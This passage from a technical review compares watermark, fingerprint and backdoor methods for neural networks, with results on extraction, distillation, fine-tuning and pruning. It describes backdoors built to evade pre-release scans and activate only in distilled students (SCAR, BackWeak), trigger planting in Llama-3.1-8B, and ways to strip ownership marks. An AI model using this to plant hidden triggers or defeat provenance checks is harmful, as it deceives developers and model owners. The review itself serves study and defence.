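| SSW, from scratch | 60.00 ± 31.75 | 45.40 ± 18.26 |
| T2S | 73.87 ± 18.85 | 80.67 ± 3.95 |

T2S had reached 99.87% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of only 0.23, without true labels and with the original architecture. Mei and colleagues attribute the drop to the true labels, although the new architecture may have contributed. Results also varied widely between copies. For SSW trained from scratch, the average was 60% with a standard deviation of 32 points, so at least one of the five CIFAR-10 copies responded to fewer than 40% of the triggers.

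The T2S copies lost no accuracy, classifying 90.18% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly compared with the protected model's 89.54%. Hard labels had weakened the trigger less on CIFAR-10 and reduced accuracy to 82.01%. True labels are therefore the better option for an extractor who has them, but collecting them is much of the work that extraction is meant to avoid.

Lukas and colleagues varied the share of images for which the extractor had true labels. The conferrable examples worked less often as the share rose, but the fingerprint remained detectable when up to half of the images had true labels. Some decline is inevitable for any method, because an extractor with true labels for every image can ignore the protected model and train an independent one, on which the fingerprint should not work.

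### Pre-trained networks and adversarial training

Two other strategies removed the conferrable fingerprint without true labels for the task. One was transfer learning from a network pretrained on ImageNet. It worked with the owner's CIFAR-10 images but not with CINIC images. The copy trained on CIFAR-10 was 89.59% accurate, compared with 89.30% for the protected model.

The more effective strategy was adversarial training. At each step, the extractor calculates small changes to the training images that increase the copy's error, then trains the copy to give the original answers anyway. This teaches the copy to ignore small, computed changes, the kind of change that conferrable examples rely on.

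With pixel changes limited to 0.025 (where 1 is the full range of brightness), only 15% of the conferrable examples still worked on these copies, far below the owner's 75% threshold for recognising a copy. Independent models gave the expected answers more than half of the time, so an adversarially trained copy looks less like a copy than an independent model does. The copy's accuracy on the main task was 89.75%, so the extractor had not sacrificed performance.

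Lukas and colleagues suggest including adversarially trained models in the search for conferrable examples. They did not test this, and it might be difficult, because the search would have to find small changes that still fool models trained to resist them.

Planted triggers could be vulnerable for a similar reason. HoneypotNet uses a universal adversarial perturbation, and the default T2S trigger is also a computed pattern, optimised to capture the features of one class. But adversarial training usually protects against small changes across the whole image, and HoneypotNet replaces every pixel in a small square. Standard adversarial training might therefore not work against it, though an extractor who guessed that the trigger was a patch could train against patches instead. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Mei and colleagues report such a test.

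### Is the best-informed extractor the worst case?

Mei and colleagues justify their simulation as a worst case because the extractor knows the protected model's architecture and has its training data. Lukas and colleagues argue more explicitly that an attacker with more information can always ignore some of it and act like an attacker with less, so a fingerprint that survives the better-informed attacker must also survive the less-informed one.

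The logic is sound if it covers everything the better-informed attacker could do. Let *r*(*e*) be the trigger success rate in a copy made with extraction method *e*. Every method available to the less informed attacker is also available to the better-informed one, so

$$\min_{e\,\in\,\text{informed}} r(e)\;\le\;\min_{e\,\in\,\text{less informed}} r(e).$$

If the left side is high enough to identify a copy, the right side is too. But a simulation measures *r*(*e*) for only one method, and that rate can be far above the minimum. The simulation shows what happens if the extractor uses all the available information in the expected way, but it gives little evidence about an extractor who discards some of it.

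In the CIFAR-100 results, having more information did not make the simulated extractor better at removing the trigger. An extractor who knew the architecture, had the training images and used the full probabilities obtained a copy that responded to 95% of the T2S triggers. The same extractor could have lowered the rate to 69% by keeping only the top class of each answer, because the full probabilities also carried the trigger into the copy.

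Discarding the probabilities reduced the copy's accuracy from 65.27% to 59.49%. An extractor could remove any trigger by making a useless copy, so the worst case should include only copies accurate enough to be useful. Lukas and colleagues, for example, require at least 85.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Mei and colleagues' hard-label copies would fall below this limit, but their copies trained with true labels would meet it, as would the adversarially trained copies that lost the conferrable fingerprint.

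To simulate a more realistic worst case, an owner could train several shadow models, one for each of these strategies, and optimise the trigger for whichever model responds to it least. This would take more computation, and T2S would need a different way to estimate its gradient for hard labels. The training would still cover only the strategies the owner had thought of, but those would include the ones already known to weaken triggers.

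## Does the trigger survive attempts to remove it?

An attacker who already has a working model can try to remove the trigger by changing the model's weights. The model may be the protected one, if the owner sold it or someone leaked its files, or a copy the attacker extracted earlier. Either way, the attacker starts with weights that respond to the trigger, whereas an extractor usually starts with a new network that does not.

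The small linear models used earlier to illustrate T2S show why the starting point matters. A protected model with weights (0.8, 1) outputs 1 for both the clean query (1, 0.2) and the trigger (0, 1). A new model trained on that query alone outputs only 0.19 for the trigger. If the attacker instead continues training the protected model on the same query, its weights don't change because its answer is already correct, so the trigger output stays at 1. To remove the trigger, the attacker needs data that the protected model gets wrong, such as the query (1, 0), whose true answer is 1 but for which the model outputs 0.8. Training on both queries moves the weights to (1, 0), and the trigger output falls to 0.

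Further training of this kind, called fine-tuning, is less predictable in a neural network, where each step also affects inputs outside the training data. Its effect depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. Gan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability*, point out that many watermarks seemed to resist fine-tuning only because researchers had tested them with small learning rates, such as 0.001. A rate of 0.01 can easily erase them. Even then, some trace of the trigger may remain. Ngo and colleagues found that retraining a fine-tuned model on the original clean training set helped restore the trigger, although that set contained no triggered inputs.

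### Simulating removal near the protected model

Gan and colleagues examined models whose weights differ only slightly from those of a marked model, measuring each change relative to the size of the weights. Fine-tuning changed the weights by 14% and removed most of the trigger's effect, while accuracy stayed high. A 3% change in the direction that weakens the trigger fastest brought its success rate close to zero.

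Their method searches for such a model during training and teaches it the trigger again. The objective is

$$\min_{w}\Big[\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(y,F_w(x)\big)+\alpha\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\|w\|}\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(a,F_{w+\delta}(x\oplus t)\big)\Big],$$

where *w* stands for the protected model's weights, *y* for the true label and δ for a change to the weights. The limit ε restricts the size of that change, and α sets how much the trigger counts relative to the ordinary task. The inner maximisation represents the remover, who looks for the change that damages the trigger most. The outer minimisation represents the owner, who wants weights that classify ordinary images correctly and keep the trigger working even after that change.

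Solving the inner problem exactly is not feasible for a neural network, so Gan and colleagues approximate it with a single step:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\|w\|\,\frac{\nabla_w L}{\|\nabla_w L\|},$$

where *L* is the model's error on triggered images. In each round of training, the owner shifts the weights by δ, measures the trigger error of the shifted model, and uses the resulting gradient to update the original weights. This requires no shadow model, because the simulated remover's model is the protected model with slightly different weights.

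Gan and colleagues then tested six removal methods that they had not simulated. Three retrain the model on clean images, two delete neurons that seem to carry the trigger, and one, laundering, tries to reconstruct the trigger before removing it. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the simulation had let the weights change by only 2%, far less than the 14% change from fine-tuning in the earlier example. The table shows the trigger success rate after removal, in whole percentages, with ordinary trigger training before the slash and training with simulated removal after it.

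| Removal method | Text stamp | Noise | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 57 / 97 | 28 / 67 | 19 / 96 |
| Neural attention distillation | 48 / 91 | 4 / 24 | 3 / 89 |
| Mode connectivity repair | 17 / 85 | 11 / 69 | 11 / 87 |
| Fine-pruning | 75 / 98 | 28 / 76 | 25 / 95 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 25 / 100 | 15 / 84 | 22 / 100 |
| Neural network laundering | 21 / 69 | 1 / 3 | 67 / 94 |

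The simulation helped in all 18 comparisons and lowered accuracy by less than half a point. It helped least with the noise trigger, which laundering still removed almost completely. Unrelated images resisted laundering because they share no pattern for the attacker to reconstruct. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, their success rate fell by an average of 7 points across the six methods, compared with 39 points for the text stamp and 65 for noise. Accuracy on those classes fell by 1 to 3 points.

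The choice of simulated change seems to matter a lot. Gan and colleagues also tested an earlier method that adds random noise to the weights during training. On CIFAR-10, its triggers lost an average of 68 to 98 points, depending on the type, while ordinary triggers lost 59 to 86. Most random changes probably do the trigger little harm, so training against them does little to protect it from the changes that are harmful.

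Simulating removal helped only when the simulation used statistics from clean images. The networks use batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network according to their average and spread in the current batch of images. Gan and colleagues had at first simulated removal with batches of triggered images, whereas a remover works with clean ones. When they switched to the statistics of clean images, the average loss for the text stamp was 10 points, compared with 59 for ordinary training. With only the simulated removal or only the clean statistics, the loss was 63 or 82 points respectively, worse than with ordinary training.

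The method assumes that someone trying to remove the trigger will keep the weights close to the original ones. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker only has to preserve accuracy and can change the weights as much as that allows. They limited the distance because they had no formula linking accuracy to the weights. If an attacker extracts the model by training a new network from random weights, the new weights need not be close to the protected model's, so this simulation can't replace simulating extraction.

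### Simulating a fine-tuning run

In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) simulated a longer removal attempt. They planted 1,024 triggers in Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. Each trigger was the beginning of an ordinary English sentence, and the chosen answer was a plausible but unusual next word.

At each training step, the owner makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes it on unrelated text and measures its error on the triggers. To find out exactly how the original weights affect that error, the owner would have to differentiate through the whole fine-tuning run, as T2S does for a single step of distillation. This is infeasible for such a large model. Nasery and colleagues therefore apply the temporary copy's gradient directly to the original weights:

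$$w\leftarrow w-\mu\,\nabla L(w)-\nu\,\nabla L(\hat w).$$

*L* is the error on the triggers, ŵ stands for the weights of the fine-tuned copy, and μ and ν are step sizes. The shortcut is to assume that a small shift in the original weights would shift the fine-tuned weights by the same amount.

Nasery and colleagues tested whether the triggers survive by training the marked model for two more epochs on a set of instructions and answers. Afterwards, 99.3% of the triggers still worked, compared with 97.1% for a model marked without the simulated attacker, a loss of about 7 triggers instead of 30. The simulation did not make the model less capable, as its average score on general benchmarks was 58.7, compared with 58.0 without it. The gain in durability is small because the triggers were already durable, and the comparison covers only one model and one set of fine-tuning data. A harsher removal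 attempt would be a better test of the simulation.

An attacker can also change the inputs instead of the weights. Nasery and colleagues found that adding a fixed instruction before every prompt reduced trigger success from 99.2% to 55.1%. When they included a set of such instructions in the trigger training, the success rate with an added instruction rose to 98.5%. ComMark simulates input changes for the same purpose with images. Yang and colleagues alter ordinary training images as well as triggered ones, so that the model does not learn to treat the alterations as the trigger.

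### Removing the trigger from an extracted copy

T2S simulates only extraction, but Mei and colleagues also tested whether its trigger could survive attempts to remove it from a copy. They first used soft labels to extract a new model from the copy. Trigger success changed by less than one point in all four tests, which covered two protected models with two sets of queries each.

The trigger also survived a second extraction, even though the owner had trained only the protected model, and not the copy, to pass it on. The copy must have learned enough of the protected model's behaviour on ordinary images to pass the trigger on again. However, hard labels weakened the trigger more than soft labels did in the first extraction, and they might do so again in a second.

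Mei and colleagues also compressed the copies by storing the weights at lower precision or deleting some of them. Accuracy and trigger success changed little when they stored the weights at 8 bits or more, or deleted fewer than half of them. At 4 bits, accuracy fell sharply but trigger success stayed above 95%. Deleting more than half of the weights also sharply reduced accuracy, but trigger success stayed above 90% until they had deleted about 70%. An attacker who compressed a copy would therefore make it much less accurate before removing the trigger.

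The protected model behaved similarly. At 4 bits, it lost more than 5 points of accuracy but still gave the chosen answer to every trigger. Mei and colleagues conclude that pruning is less likely to delete the weights that recognise the trigger than those needed for the main task. But quantisation and pruning are general ways to shrink a model, and neither is designed to remove a backdoor. The tests on copies did not include fine-tuning, which is a more obvious choice for an attacker with some clean data.

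Wang and colleagues tested HoneypotNet against reconstructive neuron pruning, which uses a small set of clean images to find neurons that seem to belong to a backdoor, then deletes them. They applied it to a CIFAR-10 copy made with KnockoffNets, using 500 clean images in one test and 1,000 in another. The trigger's success rate stayed high throughout both tests. Wang and colleagues suggest that the trigger has become part of the copy's normal function, which leaves no separate group of neurons to delete. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one removal method and one data set.

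Conferrable examples might also be harder to remove because they involve no planted backdoor that an attacker could delete. Lukas and colleagues found that the examples survived fine-tuning and moderate pruning. The attacks that did remove them were adversarial training and transfer learning from a pre-trained network, both of which make a new copy of the model.

### Marks that survive extraction but not removal

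A mark that survives extraction and a few standard removal methods may still fail against a different one. *Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) developed a method for removing marks designed to survive extraction and tested it on both protected models and copies. The attacker had the model's weights and 5% of the original training data but did not know the trigger.

The table gives success rates, in whole percentages, for three triggers in copied CIFAR-10 models: the entangled trigger of Jia and colleagues, MEA-Defender, and a blended trigger, which is a pattern mixed into an image. Feature shift tuning is an older removal method based on further training.

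| Trigger | Independent model | Copy before removal | After fine-pruning | After feature shift tuning | After the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled | 18 | 100 | 82 | 5 | 6 |
| MEA-Defender | 1 | 99 | 62 | 5 | 5 |
| Blended | 2 | 39 | 42 | 14 | 3 |

The new method cut the success rates of the two strongest triggers from almost 100% to about 5%. For the entangled trigger, 5% was below the rate for independent models, so the trigger no longer identified the copy. The copies lost only 0.6 to 1.2 points of accuracy. Feature shift tuning removed these two triggers about as well but lowered accuracy by roughly 2 points. A fourth mark had mostly disappeared during extraction, leaving little to remove.

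None of the four marks was trained with a shadow model, so the study does not show whether SSW, T2S or HoneypotNet would fail too. It does show that a mark can pass or fail a test depending on the removal method. Fine-pruning left the entangled trigger working on 82% of inputs, so an owner who had tried only that method would have thought the mark secure. The tests of T2S and HoneypotNet in copies included pruning but not removal by fine-tuning, so their results may be misleading in the same way.

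Tests on the protected model can also be misleading. After feature shift tuning, the entangled trigger still worked on 24% of inputs in the protected model, but on only 5% in the copy.

Xiao and colleagues argue that resistance to extraction and resistance to older removal methods have a common cause. They measure how much triggered and ordinary inputs overlap inside the network:

$$\min_{l}\Big|\cos\big(m_l(\text{triggered}),\,m_l(\text{ordinary})\big)\Big|,$$

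where *m*ₗ is the average output of layer *l* for each group of inputs. The measure is 1 if the two averages point in the same direction in every layer and 0 if they are orthogonal in any layer. Triggers with an overlap below 0.3 mostly failed to reach copies. A high overlap should also make a trigger harder to prune, because the neurons that respond to it are needed for the main task.

Overlap did not protect against the new method. Owners usually make a triggered input by altering an ordinary image and giving the altered version a different label. The model must then learn a boundary between the two versions, and an attacker can use the new method to disturb such boundaries without knowing the trigger. HoneypotNet and the default version of T2S also alter ordinary images and assign them different labels, so they may have the same weakness.

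### Marking a group of images

Xiao and colleagues propose a remedy, the class-feature watermark, that doesn't use altered images. The owner collects images from several classes outside the model's task and gives them all the same label. For the CIFAR-10 model, they used 150 images from ten CIFAR-100 classes. No image in the set has an unaltered version with a different label, so there is no boundary between two such versions to disturb.

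The owner then fine-tunes the model with two additional goals. One is to increase the overlap between the marked images and ordinary ones, which should help the mark pass to a copy. The other is to keep the marked images close together inside the copy. This second goal involves a simulated extraction too, but a formula takes the place of a shadow model. Xiao and colleagues approximate the copy as the protected model with a small linear change, then derive a penalty for the *n* marked images:

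$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\big(\varphi(x_i)-\varphi(x_j)\big)V\Big|.$$

As in HoneypotNet, φ(*x*) is the list of features that enters the last layer. *V* contains the main directions in which the features of ordinary images vary, and the approximation implies that extraction changes the model's answers mostly along these directions. The answers for two marked images with the same position along these directions should therefore shift together during extraction.

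Keeping the marked images clustered inside the network gives the owner another way to recognise a copy. In one test, an attempt to remove the trigger reduced the share of marked images that received the chosen label from 100% to 19.6%, but the images still formed a cluster. Such a cluster tends to move towards one other label, and Xiao and colleagues say the owner can predict which one. They therefore count images that receive either label.

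By this measure, the CIFAR-10 mark succeeded on 88% to 94% of images in copies before the new removal method and 75% to 79% after it. Across five tasks, including text and speech, the rate after removal ranged from 65% to 89%. Counting two labels makes accidental matches more likely, but the rate for independent models was only 7% to 15%. The mark lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points on four tasks and by nearly 3 points on the fifth, which used larger photographs.

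Of the two training goals, increasing the overlap was enough to reach 94% in copies on CIFAR-10. Adding the simulated extraction did not raise this figure, but it reduced the spread of the marked images inside the copy to about a third, which should help the mark survive attempts to remove it later.

Xiao and colleagues designed the remedy with their own removal method in mind, so an attacker who knows about the remedy may find another approach. An owner might also combine the remedy with a shadow model. T2S can use unrelated images as triggers, and Mei and colleagues found that these survived extraction too. Neither group tested whether a class-feature watermark trained with T2S would be harder to remove.

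## Is the simulated attacker what makes the trigger survive?

A trigger can survive copying for reasons unrelated to the simulated attacker. Copies may inherit that kind of trigger even without the simulation, or the trigger may work on any model, copied or not. To measure what the simulation contributes, researchers have to train the trigger without it and keep everything else the same.

### T2S without the simulation

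Mei and colleagues ran this comparison with three kinds of trigger: their default, which is a computed pattern that captures the features of one class; blends of images from two classes, labelled as a third class; and images unrelated to the task. The protected models without the simulation received only the usual joint training on ordinary data and triggers. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of trigger success in ResNet-18 copies made with soft labels.

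| Trigger | CIFAR-10, without | CIFAR-10, with | CIFAR-100, without | CIFAR-100, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed pattern | 3.73 ± 2.58 | 99.87 ± 0.23 | 28.87 ± 17.19 | 97.40 ± 2.78 |
| Blended images | 31.30 ± 14.84 | 99.73 ± 0.12 | 21.53 ± 14.44 | 94.67 ± 2.34 |
| Unrelated images | 52.33 ± 6.66 | 94.47 ± 2.05 | 52.67 ± 10.50 | 94.60 ± 1.00 |

The simulation added between 42 and 96 points, far more than the variation between runs. In four of the six cases it changed the copies' accuracy by little more than a point. In the other two, blended images on CIFAR-10 and unrelated images on CIFAR-100, it lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

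The computed pattern had the lowest success rate on CIFAR-10 without the simulation and the highest with it, so the choice of trigger does not explain the result. Some of the 52% for unrelated images may not be inherited. A classifier has to put such images in some class, and independent CIFAR-10 models gave the chosen answer to 19% of the unrelated images in the DeepTracer tests.

This comparison removes the whole fine-tuning stage, including its three extra epochs of training. But the shadow model's error is the only part of the T2S update that involves the trigger. Without that error, the stage would be ordinary training on clean images, and there is no obvious reason that would make a trigger easier to copy. The comparison doesn't show whether a different kind of fine-tuning could make the trigger survive extraction without a shadow model.

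### A trigger that already works on clean models

In November 2025, Wang and Zhao argued that shadow models had been wrongly credited with making triggers survive. They focused on the backdoor attack of Ge and colleagues, which optimises the trigger on a shadow student. Its code was not public, so they rebuilt the attack, then applied the finished trigger to a ResNet-34 without a backdoor and to three students distilled from it. The table compares these clean models with their backdoored counterparts on CIFAR-10, when students learn from both the teacher's probabilities and the true labels.

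| Model | Clean | Backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 (teacher) | 94.41 | 97.64 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 95.64 | 91.62 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 95.33 | 94.27 |
| DenseNet | 96.40 | 95.63 |

The trigger worked slightly better on clean students than on students of the backdoored teacher. Planting the backdoor had lowered the teacher's accuracy from 91% to 74% without making the trigger more effective on its students. The trigger was in effect a universal adversarial perturbation, but anyone who tested it only on students of the backdoored teacher would have mistaken it for an inherited backdoor.

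Wang and Zhao then weakened the trigger by increasing the penalty on its mask. At the three lighter penalties, the trigger raised the probability of the chosen answer in a clean teacher by 85, 71 and 55 percentage points. The attack's success rate in MobileNet-V2 students also fell, from 92% to 86% to 76%. At the heaviest penalty, the trigger had no effect on the clean teacher and succeeded on only 6.71% of images in the student. They concluded that the attack depends on the trigger's effect on clean models rather than on the simulated distillation.

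The last result is weaker evidence than it looks because, at the heaviest penalty, the backdoored teacher gave the chosen answer to only 8.09% of triggered images. The method had failed to plant the trigger, so the student had almost no backdoor behavior to copy. A fairer test would first train a teacher to respond reliably to a weak trigger, then compare how often students copy that response with and without a shadow model.

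The finding also did not extend to the larger photographs of ImageNet-50, where the rebuilt trigger hardly ever worked on clean models.

### SCAR: a backdoor that appears only in the student

A second attack based on a shadow model tests the objection in more detail. In *Taught Well Learned Ill*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) describe SCAR, a backdoor that stays inactive in the published model but becomes active in models distilled from it. They worry that when a platform scans the published model before release and finds no backdoor, developers may assume that models distilled from it are safe too.

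The published model has to classify both ordinary and triggered images correctly. Its shadow student has to classify ordinary images correctly but give the chosen answer to triggered ones. As in T2S, the method calculates how the published model's weights *w* affect the shadow student's weights *s*. T2S looks one training step ahead, whereas SCAR treats the student as if it had finished training. At that point the gradient of the student's training loss *D* is zero, and it must stay zero when *w* changes slightly. This condition gives

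$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial w}=-\left(\frac{\partial^{2}D}{\partial s^{2}}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^{2}D}{\partial s\,\partial w}.$$

The second factor, which also appears in the T2S gradient, measures how a change in the published model changes the gradient of the student's training loss. The inverse matrix replaces the T2S step size and determines how far the student's weights move before that gradient returns to zero. This matrix is far too large to compute, so SCAR approximates its effect with repeated matrix–vector products. Even so, preparing one ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 took almost 21 hours on a single graphics card.

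SCAR chooses its trigger before training against the simulated attacker begins. It optimises a pattern that makes both a clean teacher and a clean student give the chosen answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern resembles a universal adversarial perturbation aimed at one class.

This suggests a different account of what the students inherit. If the trigger already works on clean models, the published model is the exception, because it has learned to resist the trigger. The students train on images without the trigger, so they may never learn to resist it. Distillation would then lose the resistance for the same reason it loses ordinary backdoors.

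Wang and Zhao tested this account with a simplified version of SCAR. They optimised the trigger in the same way, which still required a clean student. They then trained the published model, without a shadow student, to classify triggered images correctly. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 as they allowed larger changes to each pixel. The second column gives the increase, in points, in the chosen answer's probability in a clean teacher, and the last two give success rates.

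| Largest pixel change (out of 255) | Effect on clean teacher | Published model | MobileNet-V2 student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 | 1 | 4 |
| 16 | 70 | 1 | 33 |
| 24 | 88 | 2 | 61 |
| 32 | 90 | 2 | 87 |

A strong perturbation and a teacher trained to resist it were enough to produce most of the effect. When Wang and Zhao substituted a trigger that barely affects clean models, its success rate in the students fell to about 2%.

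The row for 16 also shows that the account is incomplete. The trigger had a large effect on the clean teacher but succeeded on only a third of images in the student, which suggests that the student had inherited some of the resistance. A shadow student could prevent this.

Chen and colleagues measured the shadow student's contribution by removing it while keeping the optimised trigger. They then distilled the published ResNet-50 into three architectures by three methods. One method matches the teacher's output probabilities, another matches its internal features, and the third matches the relationships it finds between inputs or features. Each entry gives the success rate without the shadow student, then a slash, then the rate with it.

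| Student | Outputs | Features | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 83 / 100 | 84 / 100 | 80 / 100 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 52 / 99 | 43 / 98 | 81 / 98 |
| EfficientViT | 31 / 86 | 5 / 77 | 54 / 90 |

The shadow student helped in all nine cases. It added an average of 18 points in MobileNet-V2, 40 in ShuffleNet-V2 and 54 in EfficientViT. EfficientViT gained the most even though it is a small vision transformer and the architecture least like the shadow student, a convolutional ResNet-18. Wang and Zhao tested their simplified version only on MobileNet-V2, where the shadow student helped least. Their result therefore agrees with the original ablation, but it does not support the broader conclusion that the simulation is unnecessary.

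Chen and colleagues give no measure of variation between runs for these figures, and the published model made without the shadow student was almost 3 points less accurate than the one made with it. The paper also lists a success rate of exactly 0 for every clean model, which is hard to reconcile with a trigger optimised to work on clean models. Without the success rate of SCAR's actual trigger on clean models, readers cannot tell how much of the success in students came from the published model.

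The simulation was not enough by itself either. With a white patch in place of the optimised trigger, SCAR's success rate in students was 1% to 2%. With a trigger that slightly warps the image, it reached only 21%. T2S did much better with unoptimised triggers, such as unrelated images. Its task is easier in one respect, because the protected model is allowed to respond to the trigger, whereas SCAR's published model must pass on a response that it does not show.

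### Slow fine-tuning without a shadow model

Wang and Zhao's own attack, BackWeak, never uses a shadow model. It starts with a clean model and a trigger that hardly affects it, then fine-tunes the model on triggered images in very small steps. On CIFAR-10, the trigger succeeded on 93% to 99% of images in students that learned from the teacher's probabilities and the true labels, compared with 3% to 4% in clean students. These results are much better evidence of an inherited backdoor than those for the rebuilt version of Ge and colleagues' attack.

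The published model gave the chosen answer to practically every triggered image whether fine-tuning was fast or slow, but the speed made a large difference in the student. There, the trigger worked 3.64% of the time at the fastest speed, 33.52% at a slower one and 97.43% at a slower one still.

Wang and Zhao suggest that fast training lets the model learn the trigger as an isolated exception, while slow training gradually adjusts features the model also uses for ordinary images. Those adjustments affect the model's answers to clean images, which the student learns from. The published model's accuracy fits this explanation, since it fell from 91% at the fastest training speed to 87% at the speed that worked well. Similarly, in the linear models used earlier to illustrate T2S, a trigger could pass through a single output only if the owner altered some clean answers.

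A plain white patch has almost no effect on clean models, but it still transferred this way, with success rates of 75% to 91% in MobileNet-V2 students. So transfer doesn't require a shadow model or an adversarial pattern.

BackWeak was less reliable on ImageNet-50. Students that learned from the teacher's probabilities responded to 70% to 81% of triggered images in the main tests. In one comparison, a more visible trigger reduced this rate from 73% to 43%. In another, leaving out random changes to the trigger's position reduced it to 28%.

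Success also depended on how the student was trained. In the main tests, students gave equal weight to the teacher's answers and the true labels, and learned from heavily softened probabilities. Success on CIFAR-10 fell to 19% when the teacher's answers received only a tenth of the weight, and to 21% when the probabilities were not softened.

An extractor who trains only on raw probabilities falls between these conditions. The trigger should be helped by the lack of true labels but hurt by the lack of softening. Wang and Zhao tested neither that combination nor hard labels. Their results show that distillation can transfer a trigger without a shadow model, but not that slow fine-tuning would protect an owner against extraction as well as T2S does.

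BackWeak and SCAR also responded differently to neural attention distillation, which removes backdoors by retraining a model with the help of a cleaned copy. When Wang and Zhao applied it to a BackWeak teacher before distilling the student, the attack success rate in the student fell from 98% to 3%. The rate in students stayed between 89% and almost 100% when Chen and colleagues applied it to a SCAR teacher.

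Wang and Zhao argue that attacks such as SCAR survive because they exploit a weakness that clean models already have, so there is no planted backdoor to remove. That is plausible, but the removal was harsher in the BackWeak test, where it reduced the teacher's accuracy from 88% to 71%, than in the SCAR test, where accuracy fell from 92% to 88%. A milder removal might have left more of the BackWeak trigger intact.

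### Tying the trigger to the task

Owners can also try to make the trigger survive without simulating the extractor. For their entangled watermarks, Jia and colleagues add a term to the training objective that mixes triggered inputs with ordinary ones in the network's feature space. An extractor who copies the features needed for the task should then also copy the response to the trigger.

The design in Lv, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MEA-Defender*, does this with both the input and the output. To make a trigger, the owner might paste part of a car photograph onto the right half of an airplane photograph and label the result "bird". The image contains only features that the model needs for its ordinary task. For a trigger image *t* made from images *x*₁ and *x*₂, the watermark part of the objective combines

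$$\mathrm{KL}\big(F(t),F(x_1)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(F(t),F(x_2)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \ell\big(a,F(t)\big),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *F* the protected model and *a* the chosen answer. The first expression keeps the output for the trigger close to the outputs for the airplane and the car. The second pushes it towards "bird".

These aims conflict, so Lv and colleagues use an algorithm that adjusts the weight given to each aim during training to make the combined gradient as small as possible. They also train the model to label any other mixture of the two classes as "car" or "airplane". Because of this extra training, a copy labeled 5% of these other mixtures as "bird", instead of 48%.

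Their ablation shows that the tie to the outputs matters. With only the push towards "bird", the trigger succeeded on 81% of images in the protected CIFAR-10 model and 27% in the copy. With both expressions, the rates were 100% and 76%. Part of the gain in the copy may come from the trigger working better in the protected model, but the copy also kept a larger share of the protected model's success rate, about three quarters instead of a third.

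The T2S ablation used blended triggers inspired by this design, so the two studies can be roughly compared, although their networks and extraction procedures differed. With ordinary training on blended images, the trigger's success rate in the extracted copies was 27% in Lv and colleagues' study and 31% in Mei and colleagues' study. Tying the outputs together raised Lv and colleagues' figure to 76%, and simulating the extractor raised Mei and colleagues' figure to almost 100%. These results suggest that when the extractor has soft labels, a well-designed objective can achieve much of what a simulation achieves.

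The simulation seems to have a clearer advantage with hard labels. Lv and colleagues report that their mark did not survive hard-label extraction, but *Neural Honeytrace* later measured 41% for the same mark on CIFAR-10, so it may sometimes partly survive. In Mei and colleagues' tests, hard labels removed most of the entangled watermarks but left most of the T2S triggers working.

Results for the designs without a simulation vary widely between studies. The success rate of entangled watermarks in CIFAR-10 copies ranged from 15% in tests by Mei and colleagues to almost 100% in tests by Xiao and colleagues. Lv and colleagues found 19%, but only 26% of their triggers worked in the protected model before copying, so their comparison is weak evidence about the effect of copying.

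MEA-Defender has also proved hard to reproduce. Mei and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because the released code gave lower success rates than most of those in the original paper. They also complained that the paper reports both 84.40% and 71.05% under identical conditions. Those figures come from different networks, although the smaller VGG-style network does have rates of 84.40% in one test and 76.20% in another. Because these discrepancies are so large, an ablation within one study is better evidence of the simulation's effect than a comparison between studies.

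### Which methods the objection affects

The objection that a trigger is only a universal perturbation applies most directly when the method optimises the trigger pattern on a model trained on clean images and nothing stops the pattern from working on other clean models. SCAR, HoneypotNet and the attack of Ge and colleagues all fit this description. However, HoneypotNet's patch rarely worked on hard-label copies of an unprotected model, so a trigger made this way will not necessarily fire on clean models.

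SSW also optimises its triggers, but its negative model seems to have kept them specific to marked models. Mei and colleagues found that the triggers' average success rate on unmarked models was at most 3%.

The objection does not explain the main T2S result, because the default triggers hardly ever work on unmarked models. The ablation also counts against it. The computed pattern succeeded only 3.73% of the time in copies of the protected model trained without the simulation, and it would have worked there too if it could make any classifier output "frog". Mei and colleagues do not report rates on unmarked models for blended or unrelated images, but those triggers are unlikely to work on classifiers in general, because their rates were much lower without the simulation.

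Slow fine-tuning is a more serious alternative explanation for why the trigger survives in T2S. After pre-training with an initial learning rate of 0.1, T2S fine-tunes the protected model at 0.005, so it also makes fairly small changes to a trained network. The low learning rate cannot fully explain the result, because the trigger affects those updates only through the shadow model. But the owner might get a similar result by training the protected model directly on the triggers at the same rate.

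Neither group ran that comparison. It would keep the pre-trained model, triggers and number of epochs the same, but replace the shadow model's error with the protected model's own. If copies responded to the triggers equally often after either kind of training, owners could do without the shadow model and the computationally intensive second-order gradient. If copies responded less often without the shadow model, particularly with hard labels, the difference would measure what the simulated attacker adds.

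## Does the trigger also fire on models that were not copied?

A trigger that fires on every classifier would pass all the survival tests described so far, but it would not help an owner tell a copy from any other model. Wang and Zhao rebuilt an attack with a similar problem. Its trigger fired about as often on clean CIFAR-10 models as on backdoored ones.

A trigger is stronger evidence of copying when copies give the chosen answer much more often than independent models do. If copies give it for 85% of triggers and independent models for 42%, a copy is about twice as likely to give it for any one trigger. If the rates are 98% and 75%, a copy is only 1.3 times as likely, even though the triggers survive copying better.

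### Conferrable examples on new models

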